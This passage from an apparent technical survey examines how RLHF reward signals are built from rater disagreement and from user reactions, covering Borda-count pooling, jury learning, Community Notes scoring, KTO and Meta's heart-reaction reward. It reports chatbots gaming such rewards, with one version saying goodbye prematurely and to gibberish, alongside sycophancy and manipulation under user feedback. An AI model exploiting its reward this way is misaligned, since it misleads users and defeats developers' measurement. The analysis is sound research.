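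The raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decision. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This is good evidence that most weren't misreading the post, but weaker evidence that their values differed, because two people could highlight the same insult and disagree because the guidelines hadn't made clear where hate speech begins. Muhumuza and colleagues had three raters per post and no information about who they were, so they couldn't separate cultural differences from personal ones.

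Other data does show differences between groups. In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But alpha was only 0.38 within each group, so a developer who recruited equal numbers of men and women would still find plenty of disagreement within both groups.

### When raters shift together

High agreement among raters can be misleading too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that working conditions could bias many raters' judgments in the same way. Raters who spend long shifts reading about abuse or suicide, with little support, might start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. This bias would be separate from raters' general preference for answers that agree with the user.

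Suppose raters would normally choose a measured answer and a comforting one equally often. If 20% of judgments come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its overall share rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 points, to 53%. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score it higher by ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Reinforcement learning can magnify this small difference. With a KL coefficient (β) of 0.1, a model that wrote the two answers equally often before training would write the comforting one about 77% of the time afterward.

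Agreement statistics wouldn't catch this because they compare raters with each other. If strain pushes everyone the same way, they may even agree more. Hiring more people from the same vendor doesn't help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this using a standard formula for clustered samples. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the sample size must be divided by

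1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9

which leaves the equivalent of only about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't make the 3-point shift any larger. It makes the estimate less certain, so a developer who assumed 1,000 independent opinions would be far too confident.

These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The idea is plausible, and developers could test it because they have the timestamps and rater IDs. They could check whether choices change over a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, controlling for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, and could have rested raters from another vendor judge some of the same pairs.

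### What pooling does to a minority

Now suppose that raters make no mistakes and work in perfect conditions. Pooling their choices can still give a bad result. Say that 60% of people gain 1 unit of welfare from answer A rather than answer B, and 40% lose 10 units. Everyone picks the answer that is better for them, so A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this by scoring A higher than B by

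ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

But the average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so B is better by 3.4 units per person. The reward model can't account for this, because a vote from someone who loses 10 counts the same as a vote from someone who gains 1. If the old policy wrote each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the new policy will write A about 98% of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most customers get a slightly more relevant answer, but some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college.

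Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins, so the winner is the one preferred in the largest share of its pairwise comparisons. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

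The rule can produce surprising results. Suppose 60 raters rank the partisan answer about the quarrel first, the careful answer second and a bare list of helplines last, while another 40 rank the careful answer first, the list second and the partisan answer last.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Careful | 60 | 80 | 140 |
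| Helplines | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The careful answer wins even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer the partisan one, which would win if the helplines weren't an option. An answer that hardly anyone wants can therefore change which of the others the reward model scores higher, so the developer has another reason to consider which answers raters see.

Raters could also manipulate the outcome. If the 60 falsely ranked the helplines above the careful answer, the partisan answer would win with 120 points, against 100 for the helplines and 80 for the careful answer. Most paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a public chatbot might.

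Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that if people's differences behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the order learned from their pooled comparisons matches average welfare. In general, though, no method can recover average welfare from comparisons alone, however many the developer collects.

Average welfare isn't obviously the right goal either. There is no agreed unit for comparing one person's loss of 10 with another's gain of 1, and a system that counted strength of feeling would encourage people to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Pell Grant example works because we already know, without relying on the votes, how much the money matters to a poor student.

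### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to train on every rating instead of the majority vote. Ali and colleagues found that this reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, and that five-point ratings reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no version of the same data. Both differences may partly reflect the amount of data, because majority voting turns 5,475 ratings into at most one label for each of 1,761 responses, and the yes-or-no version left out the neutral ratings.

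A soft label records how raters split in a single training target. If two of three raters label a post as hate speech and the third calls it offensive, the target is 67% hate speech and 33% offensive, instead of the majority label, "hate speech". Muhumuza and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels, and with a model that had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs.

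| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate-or-offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Neither alternative made the model more accurate on disputed posts, but both made it less confident when it was wrong. The confidence result seems more informative, because measuring accuracy requires one correct label per post, and these posts don't clearly have one.

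 Averaging the 106 outputs also put back much of the majority's influence that the separate outputs had removed.

Modelling every rater takes a lot of resources and works poorly for people who labelled only a few items. Belay and colleagues therefore measured agreement between each pair of raters, used a clustering algorithm to group those who tended to agree, and trained a model to predict each group's label. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this generally predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling individuals. But they scored the predictions against majority labels, so the test shows that minority views help predict the majority label and doesn't establish that the system serves minorities better.

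Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group judgments by the values behind them, using raters' written reasons, an expert list of values or the raters' backgrounds. They aim for calibration within each group, so that if the model predicts a 70% chance that people with certain values will label something "toxic", about 70% of those people's labels are "toxic". When raters compare two answers, the reward for each answer depends on the value group, and each group has its own setting for how consistently its members choose the higher-scoring answer. Their method beat the alternatives they tested, but a developer still has to decide which group's reward to use when training a chatbot.

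In jury learning, a developer specifies whose judgments count, so other people can see the choice and dispute it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment. Its average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. The developer chooses the makeup of the jury, perhaps half women and half men, and the software repeatedly draws raters who fit and combines their predicted verdicts. When 18 online moderators designed juries for toxic comments, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications.

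A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Even without labels showing which was which, the model detected much more unexplained variation in the combined data than in either half. On jailbreak prompts, an ordinary reward model scored the unsafe answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range made this mistake 32% of the time when judged by its average score, but only 13% of the time when judged by the bottom of the range. So the improvement came from being cautious about disputed answers, which also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The same caution could make a chatbot avoid any answer that a minority dislikes, even if the answer is good.

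### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

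rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's own helpfulness score, i_n, is what remains after accounting for these, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. All 80 in the first camp rate one note helpful (1), and all 20 in the second rate it unhelpful (0). Its average is 0.8. Another note gets an average of 0.7 from each camp. A simple average favours the first note, but the formula explains its ratings with a baseline of 0.5 and a viewpoint of −0.5. The second note has a baseline of 0.7 and needs no viewpoint at all, so it wins. (This leaves out differences in generosity and a penalty that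 pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

Li and colleagues propose using this score to train language models. A reward model would predict how various kinds of raters would judge a note, and the resulting i_n would be the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, and in 2025 it was a proposal without training results. *Supernotes* (2024) had already used a related idea to choose between finished notes. In its system, one model checked that each candidate followed basic fact-checking principles, and another then predicted how a random sample of raters would judge it.

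Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI-written notes on X over three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. Raters on the right scored them only about one point higher, so agreement across political groups was weaker than the overall result suggests.

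X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, 0.21 against 0.18. This is evidence that AI can write broadly acceptable notes, but it doesn't show whether training on such agreement works, because their system followed detailed prompts and had not learned from the ratings.

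Training might make some problems worse. Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. A true statement that one group rejects would also get a low score. The method also needs people to divide along fairly stable lines, which they do more over elections than over personal decisions such as whether to phone a friend.

### Who gets asked

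None of these methods can recover the views of people the developer never asked. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They talked to 21 models, often about their values or controversial topics, and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the rater and includes samples designed to match the populations of the UK and the US. Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, with raters from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

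| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Not in English | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last column matters because a dataset with one rater per prompt can't directly show how people disagree about the same answers. PRISM partly makes up for this because different people happened to ask very similar questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when their questions were essentially the same.

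Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate different groups choosing one model for everyone. Small groups were more likely to make a poor choice. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited women and non-binary people less well. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white people in the US data made choices that were better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was a US participant's first choice only 45% of the time when compared with three others picked at random.

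The models' answers vary less than the public's preferences. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that the models' English answers matched the preferences of only 41%. Asking a wider range of people therefore helps only if they also see a wider range of answers.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on feedback from different groups of raters and found that the models differed by 3 to 5 percentage points in toxicity or emotional awareness, depending on which groups they compared. The training method and how they handled disagreement made more difference, at least on their prompts, which were all related to gender.

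### One written standard or several targets?

A developer could avoid much of this by writing down what a good answer is and training raters to apply that standard. Users would then get more predictable treatment, and critics would have a text to criticise. If an answer broke a rule, the developer could correct the rule or the rater. A standard can also protect people from popular but harmful preferences. Kirk and colleagues note that people may want things that are bad for them or others, such as a chatbot that seems too human for its users' good. A developer also shouldn't settle some questions by vote, such as whether a drug is safe with alcohol.

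Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles can impose a narrow set of values and hide disagreement instead of resolving it. Somebody still has to write the principles, and raters have to interpret words like "harmful". High agreement after careful training may only mean raters have learned the developer's opinion. This is fine if the developer wants to measure compliance with a rule, but not if it wants to know what the public thinks.

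The alternative is to make disagreement part of the target. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views people hold, so the woman with the unreliable friend would read the case for ending the friendship and for giving the friend another chance. Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that someone specifies, which overlaps with training for individual users. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population would.

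Matching the distribution of a population's answers makes sense for predicting a survey but seems a poor way to give advice, because the woman would get one answer or the other at random. Errors in matching are also easy to miss. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swapped the groups' rates would still match the overall 50% while misrepresenting both groups. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have tried to train models to match a distribution of human values.

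Using a single target can also exclude good answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the date of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 locally relevant prompts, and three of them judged three answers to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

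That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more acceptable answers. The result does show that a rater who has to pick one winner will often reject an answer she would have been happy with. The evidence that Malaysians hold distinct and coherent views about these prompts comes from some of their written reasons, not from this figure.

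A developer can use different approaches for different questions, such as requiring accuracy about dates and drugs while letting a chatbot offer more than one view of a friendship. Choosing an approach is difficult when people disagree about whether a question is a matter of fact, harm or taste, because someone has to decide that first and the ratings don't show which it is.

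## Training a reward model on users' reactions

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, which contain much more information than a user's reaction to a single answer. If the woman whose friend keeps cancelling clicks a heart under the partisan answer, the developer doesn't learn how she would have reacted to the careful answer, which she never saw. The few reactions the developer gets are also scattered across conversations about quarrels, recipes and tax forms.

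When a user reacts to a single answer, with no alternative to compare it to, the reaction can depend on the user, the prompt or the earlier conversation. In a comparison between two answers, these are the same for both, so they can't explain why one won. For example, people who ask for a bedtime story may leave more hearts than people who ask about tax, whatever the chatbot writes. A model trained on those hearts could learn to recognise bedtime stories instead of good answers.

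### Predicting the click

The simplest solution is a classifier that estimates the probability p that an answer will get a reaction, given the conversation so far. Training minimises a loss called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −log p if the user reacted, and −log(1 − p) if not

The developer can then use p as the reward. The classifier learns from single answers, but it can rank two answers to the same prompt by scoring each one.

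Han and colleagues at Meta tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the other 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But every answer in this test had a label, and raters had produced the labels by comparing two answers, whereas users don't react to every answer and usually see only one at a time.

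The rarity of reactions such as hearts is also a problem. If one answer in a thousand gets a heart, a classifier that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time. Developers can add more positive examples to the training data, but this inflates the predicted probabilities. Raising the share of positives from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 111, so an answer with a true 0.2% chance of a heart gets a score of about 18%. The ranking of answers stays the same, at least in theory, so developers can still use the scores to choose between them.

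It is harder to know what to do with silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues treat feedback such as copying an answer as a product of two things (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*):

observed feedback = preference × willingness to react

Each label is 1 if the user clicked a heart and 0 if not, so a 0 may come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who liked it without reacting. Suppose 90% of users like a clear factual answer and 0.05% of those click a heart, while 60% like a warm goodbye and 0.3% of those click. The factual answer then gets a heart from 0.045% of users and the goodbye from 0.18%. A classifier that predicted hearts perfectly would score the goodbye four times as high, even though fewer users like it, and using that score as the reward would build in this selection bias.

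Wang and colleagues train one estimator for preference and another for willingness to react, then use both to estimate how likely it is that each silent user liked the answer. They tested the method on datasets with known ratings by simulating users who reacted to only some of the answers they liked. On one dataset, a model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, while the corrected model explained 52%. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it correctly estimates why users were silent, which can't be confirmed from clicks alone.

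### Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation

Another solution trains the language model directly on the labelled answers, without a reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. A developer might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down as the labels. The method is named after two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, and typically feel losses more strongly.

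For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO first calculates how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to write that answer:

r = log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, which is the average of r over the new policy's own answers. Each example then has a value:

v = λ_D · sigmoid(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

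v = λ_U · sigmoid(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. Minimising it makes desirable answers more likely relative to the reference point and undesirable ones less likely. If the model makes a desirable answer more likely through a crude change that also moves the model far from the old policy, z₀ rises too and cancels some of the gain. This is meant to make the model learn what was good about the answer. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

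β controls how quickly the value levels off. With β = 0.1, an example has the most influence when r equals z₀, and only about 11% as much when r is 35 higher or lower. KTO therefore mostly ignores a liked answer that the model has become far less likely to write. This is useful if the user clicked by mistake, but it can also make the model miss a difficult lesson. DPO, by contrast, makes its largest updates on pairs that the model orders wrongly.

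The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With the 700 thumbs-up and 1,500 thumbs-down in the earlier illustration of selection bias, each thumbs-up would count 2.1 to 3.2 times as much as a thumbs-down. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight.

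KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. However, most of the data in these experiments came from splitting preference pairs into good and bad answers. The experiments show that KTO can work without pairs, but they don't test whether it works with users who choose when to click. The researchers recommend KTO for data that is already binary, especially if one label is much rarer, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs. They also warn that KTO's default settings favour the majority when people disagree.

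Researchers continue to use KTO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to train models to write code. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which studied manipulation with simulated users.

Meta chose a classifier, which can score answers the model has just written, while KTO learns from stored answers that go out of date. A developer can also use the classifier to compare models before release.

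### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies receive one. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to long-term satisfaction, they compared the share of new users' first-day replies that received each kind of reaction with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for factors including how many prompts each user had sent and how often they had generated images.

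| Reaction on the first day | Change in odds of staying, per 10-point rise in its share |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

An 8% rise in the odds would take a user from a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. Hearts had the strongest positive relationship with staying, so it was reasonable to choose them over thumbs-up. But the correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts would keep more users. Someone who already likes the product, or is just cheerful, may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

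The researchers then built a dataset of a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart. At the rate users normally leave hearts, it takes about 100 million replies to find that many. They trained a classifier, P[Love], from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its input was the latest prompt and reply, plus up to ten earlier turns. On 5,000 later conversations, it had an 85% chance of scoring a random reply with a heart above a random one without. Those replies came from different conversations, so the classifier may have done this partly by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts.

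In a better test, Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged each version's P[Love] scores, and compared the averages with how much each version had changed the rate of heart reactions in A/B tests with real users. The correlation was 0.95. This is strong evidence that Meta could use P[Love] to spot an unpopular version before release, although with only ten versions a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

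### Three rewards on separate prompts

Training for heart reactions alone could make the chatbot charming but unhelpful or unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore used three reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on raters' preference pairs, the safety model on pairs in which experts had marked safety violations, and P[Love] on users' heart reactions. They combined the three using a version of Mixture of Judges, a framework for training on several objectives that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) had developed in *The Perfect Blend*.

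Every version in the comparison had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Each reward model had its own prompts. The helpfulness model was used with instruction and reasoning prompts, the safety model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] with prompts from ordinary users. The weights set how much each of these tasks counted in training. They did not combine the three scores into one reward for each answer.

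At each step, the policy generated four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one that the reward model for that prompt's task scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. If the prompt belonged to the P[Love] task and one of the answers was a warm but pointless goodbye, the helpfulness model would not lower that answer's score. Helpfulness training on other prompts could still discourage such answers, because all three tasks changed the same weights, but scoring every answer for helpfulness would be a more direct safeguard.

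### What happened when users tried it

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures come from offline tests.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
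| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million replies, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The reported 95% confidence intervals for the increase are roughly 19–37% for the aggressive version and 1–19% for the moderate one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though Meta randomised by user and one user can leave many hearts. The aggressive version's gain still looks secure, but the moderate version's could be due to chance.

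More hearts might not bring many more users back. The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the relationship between hearts and retention were entirely causal, that increase would raise a new user's odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues published live results for reactions but not for retention.

The reported 4% and 16% drops in helpfulness are percentages of the baseline's reward score, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave those differences unchanged, yet it would turn the 16% drop into about 2%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 correspond to raters choosing the baseline's answer about 52% of the time against the moderate version and 56% against the aggressive one. The aggressive version's loss of helpfulness is noticeable, but smaller than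 "16%" suggests.

The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, so this training would most change the answers given to users like the woman who has fallen out with her friend. In one example, a user says that the day is going badly. The baseline model's reply is sympathetic and ends with "What's on your mind?" The heart-trained model's reply is also sympathetic, but it replaces the question with a reminder that tough times are temporary and a list of resources. Across the test, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

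Han and colleagues found that the P[Love] classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, even though some users had left hearts on answers they believed were correct. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out training examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour hardly helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

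### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often left a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. P[Love] learned this association correctly, but it could not distinguish hearts caused by the farewell from hearts left by users who had already decided to leave. The policy then began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye after each message.

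The moderate version didn't get stuck repeating itself like this, but it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These changes are awkward because Meta had chosen the signal partly for its correlation with people coming back. They could also make advice worse, since someone asking whether to end a friendship may first need a question about what happened, then encouragement.

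The average P[Love] score ranked the three versions correctly and rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. These increases are not directly comparable with changes in the rate of heart reactions because the training data contained extra hearts. Still, both were larger than the live gains of 9.7% and 28%, as one would expect if training had partly exploited the classifier.

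### How far do other objectives and careful weights help?

Han and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They combine hearts with helpfulness and safety rewards, try several weights, and stop before the side effects become serious. They consider the moderate version a healthy balance. They also recommend using P[Love] to approve new models only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

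This seems a sensible way to use hearts for adjusting tone. The moderate version lost little helpfulness, and the safety reward probably prevented a much larger rise in violations. But violations still rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the moderate version's gain in hearts was uncertain. The weights also can't protect a quality that no reward measures. Neither P[Love] nor the safety model was meant to check facts, so protecting accuracy depended on how well the raters who produced the helpfulness data had spotted errors.

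The weights may also need tuning again whenever the model or its users change. *The Perfect Blend*, the Mixture of Judges paper, had already objected that people often choose such weights by intuition and that the results don't generalise. Han and colleagues suggest a stronger alternative for future work, which is to reward a high P[Love] score only if the same answer also scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye at the end of a conversation could pass this test, while a goodbye in response to gibberish should fail. The method would still depend on the helpfulness model being right, but it would address the weakness created by separate prompts.

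### Later production studies

One way to avoid exploiting a reward model is to train directly on users' reactions. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an A/B test in a video recommender where this increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for a learned reward model. Direct training is harder for chatbots that rely on heart reactions, because only 1 in 1,000 replies gets one, while a recommender can measure how long someone watches each video.

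*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and used raters' preferences as the main reward.

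Their reasons closely match the problems with hearts. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but clicked when they got the final answer, so the classifier rated long answers above questions. They also tended to click at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, which Nie and colleagues connected to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Positive reactions were much more common in some activities than others, so a classifier could get good results by, for example, recognising romantic role-play. The classifier also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

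The team kept the classifiers for "thumbs-up" and "continue", but only to help choose training examples. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, the classifiers' scores helped rank them, and the next model learned from the top-ranked ones. This limits how far the next model can exploit a classifier, because that model learns from a fixed set of answers and can't keep searching for ones with higher scores.

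Rater-based rewards could also fail. The twelfth version's win rate against its predecessor was 70.7% under a reward model trained on user conversations, but 43.7% under one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then treated any win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, with use per active user rising by up to 19.4%.

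People don't necessarily benefit from using a chatbot more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it analysed, conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. This is a correlation, but it shows why it is risky to reward a companion chatbot when the user continues the conversation.

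Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tried to rely less on any single behaviour. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to make 39 predictions about what users would do next, including whether they would gain an insight, agree, complain, write a longer message or return within several days. The reward was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, with negative weights for unwanted behaviour.

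In simulated conversations, a reward based only on users' agreement achieved 95% of the full combination's improvement in predicted retention. Rewards of this kind also led users to write shorter messages and express less distress, but Zhu and colleagues attributed the drop in distress to users disclosing less, not feeling better. A combination of 26 signals avoided this trade-off, increasing appreciation and positive emotion without significantly changing distress. Because the users were simulated and the judges were language models, these results are mainly useful for finding problems before release.

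The researchers used the combined score to pick better and worse answers, then trained the new model on those pairs. In a live A/B test, the model significantly improved long-term retention, and users showed more of the positive behaviour that the team associated with progress in therapy. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to maximise the same score in an offline experiment, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text added little.

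## Learning from what users write next

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a way of training on users' messages with the following example. A user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and tells it to answer only YES or NO. It replies that yes, water is wet, and she writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Her message shows which part of the answer was wrong and what she wanted instead.

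### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues use the complaint to produce a better answer. They prompt an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to revise its answer in light of the user's follow-up. They also instruct it to follow safety guidelines even if the user objects, and not to make the answer much longer unless the user asks. For the water question, the rewrite would be just "YES". The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, so the researchers can train on it with DPO even though the user saw only one answer.

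A model also reads the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how she likes to be answered. This summary, called a persona, is added to the prompt in training so that the model being trained can learn, for example, to be brief only with people who like brevity.

Following a complaint can also make an answer worse, so Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model, given the persona, scored below the original. They also dropped pairs whose original answer was short, reasoning that vague prompts tend to get short answers. This filter would have removed the YES-or-NO exchange. Training raised the score on their main test by more than 20 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The method therefore relies heavily on a conventional reward model to decide which complaints to learn from.

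The training conversations came from WildChat, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on another company's output. The users' complaints were still about ChatGPT's original answers. If ChatGPT had broken the YES-or-NO rule and Llama had followed it, Llama's answer would still have been followed by a complaint about breaking the rule.

The main test used prompts from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging them as each user might. The table also includes two standard benchmarks scored by an LLM judge.

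| Training | WildChat users' prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Answers ranked by a generic reward | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Answers ranked by a user-specific reward | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement from training on rewrites didn't depend on what the user had complained about. Training on rewrites made without the complaint raised the score on the WildChat prompts by 13.8 points, and using the complaint raised it by another 5.7. On the two standard benchmarks, using the complaint added about one point or less. Ten people preferred the model trained on rewrites that used the complaint to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites made without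 the complaint.

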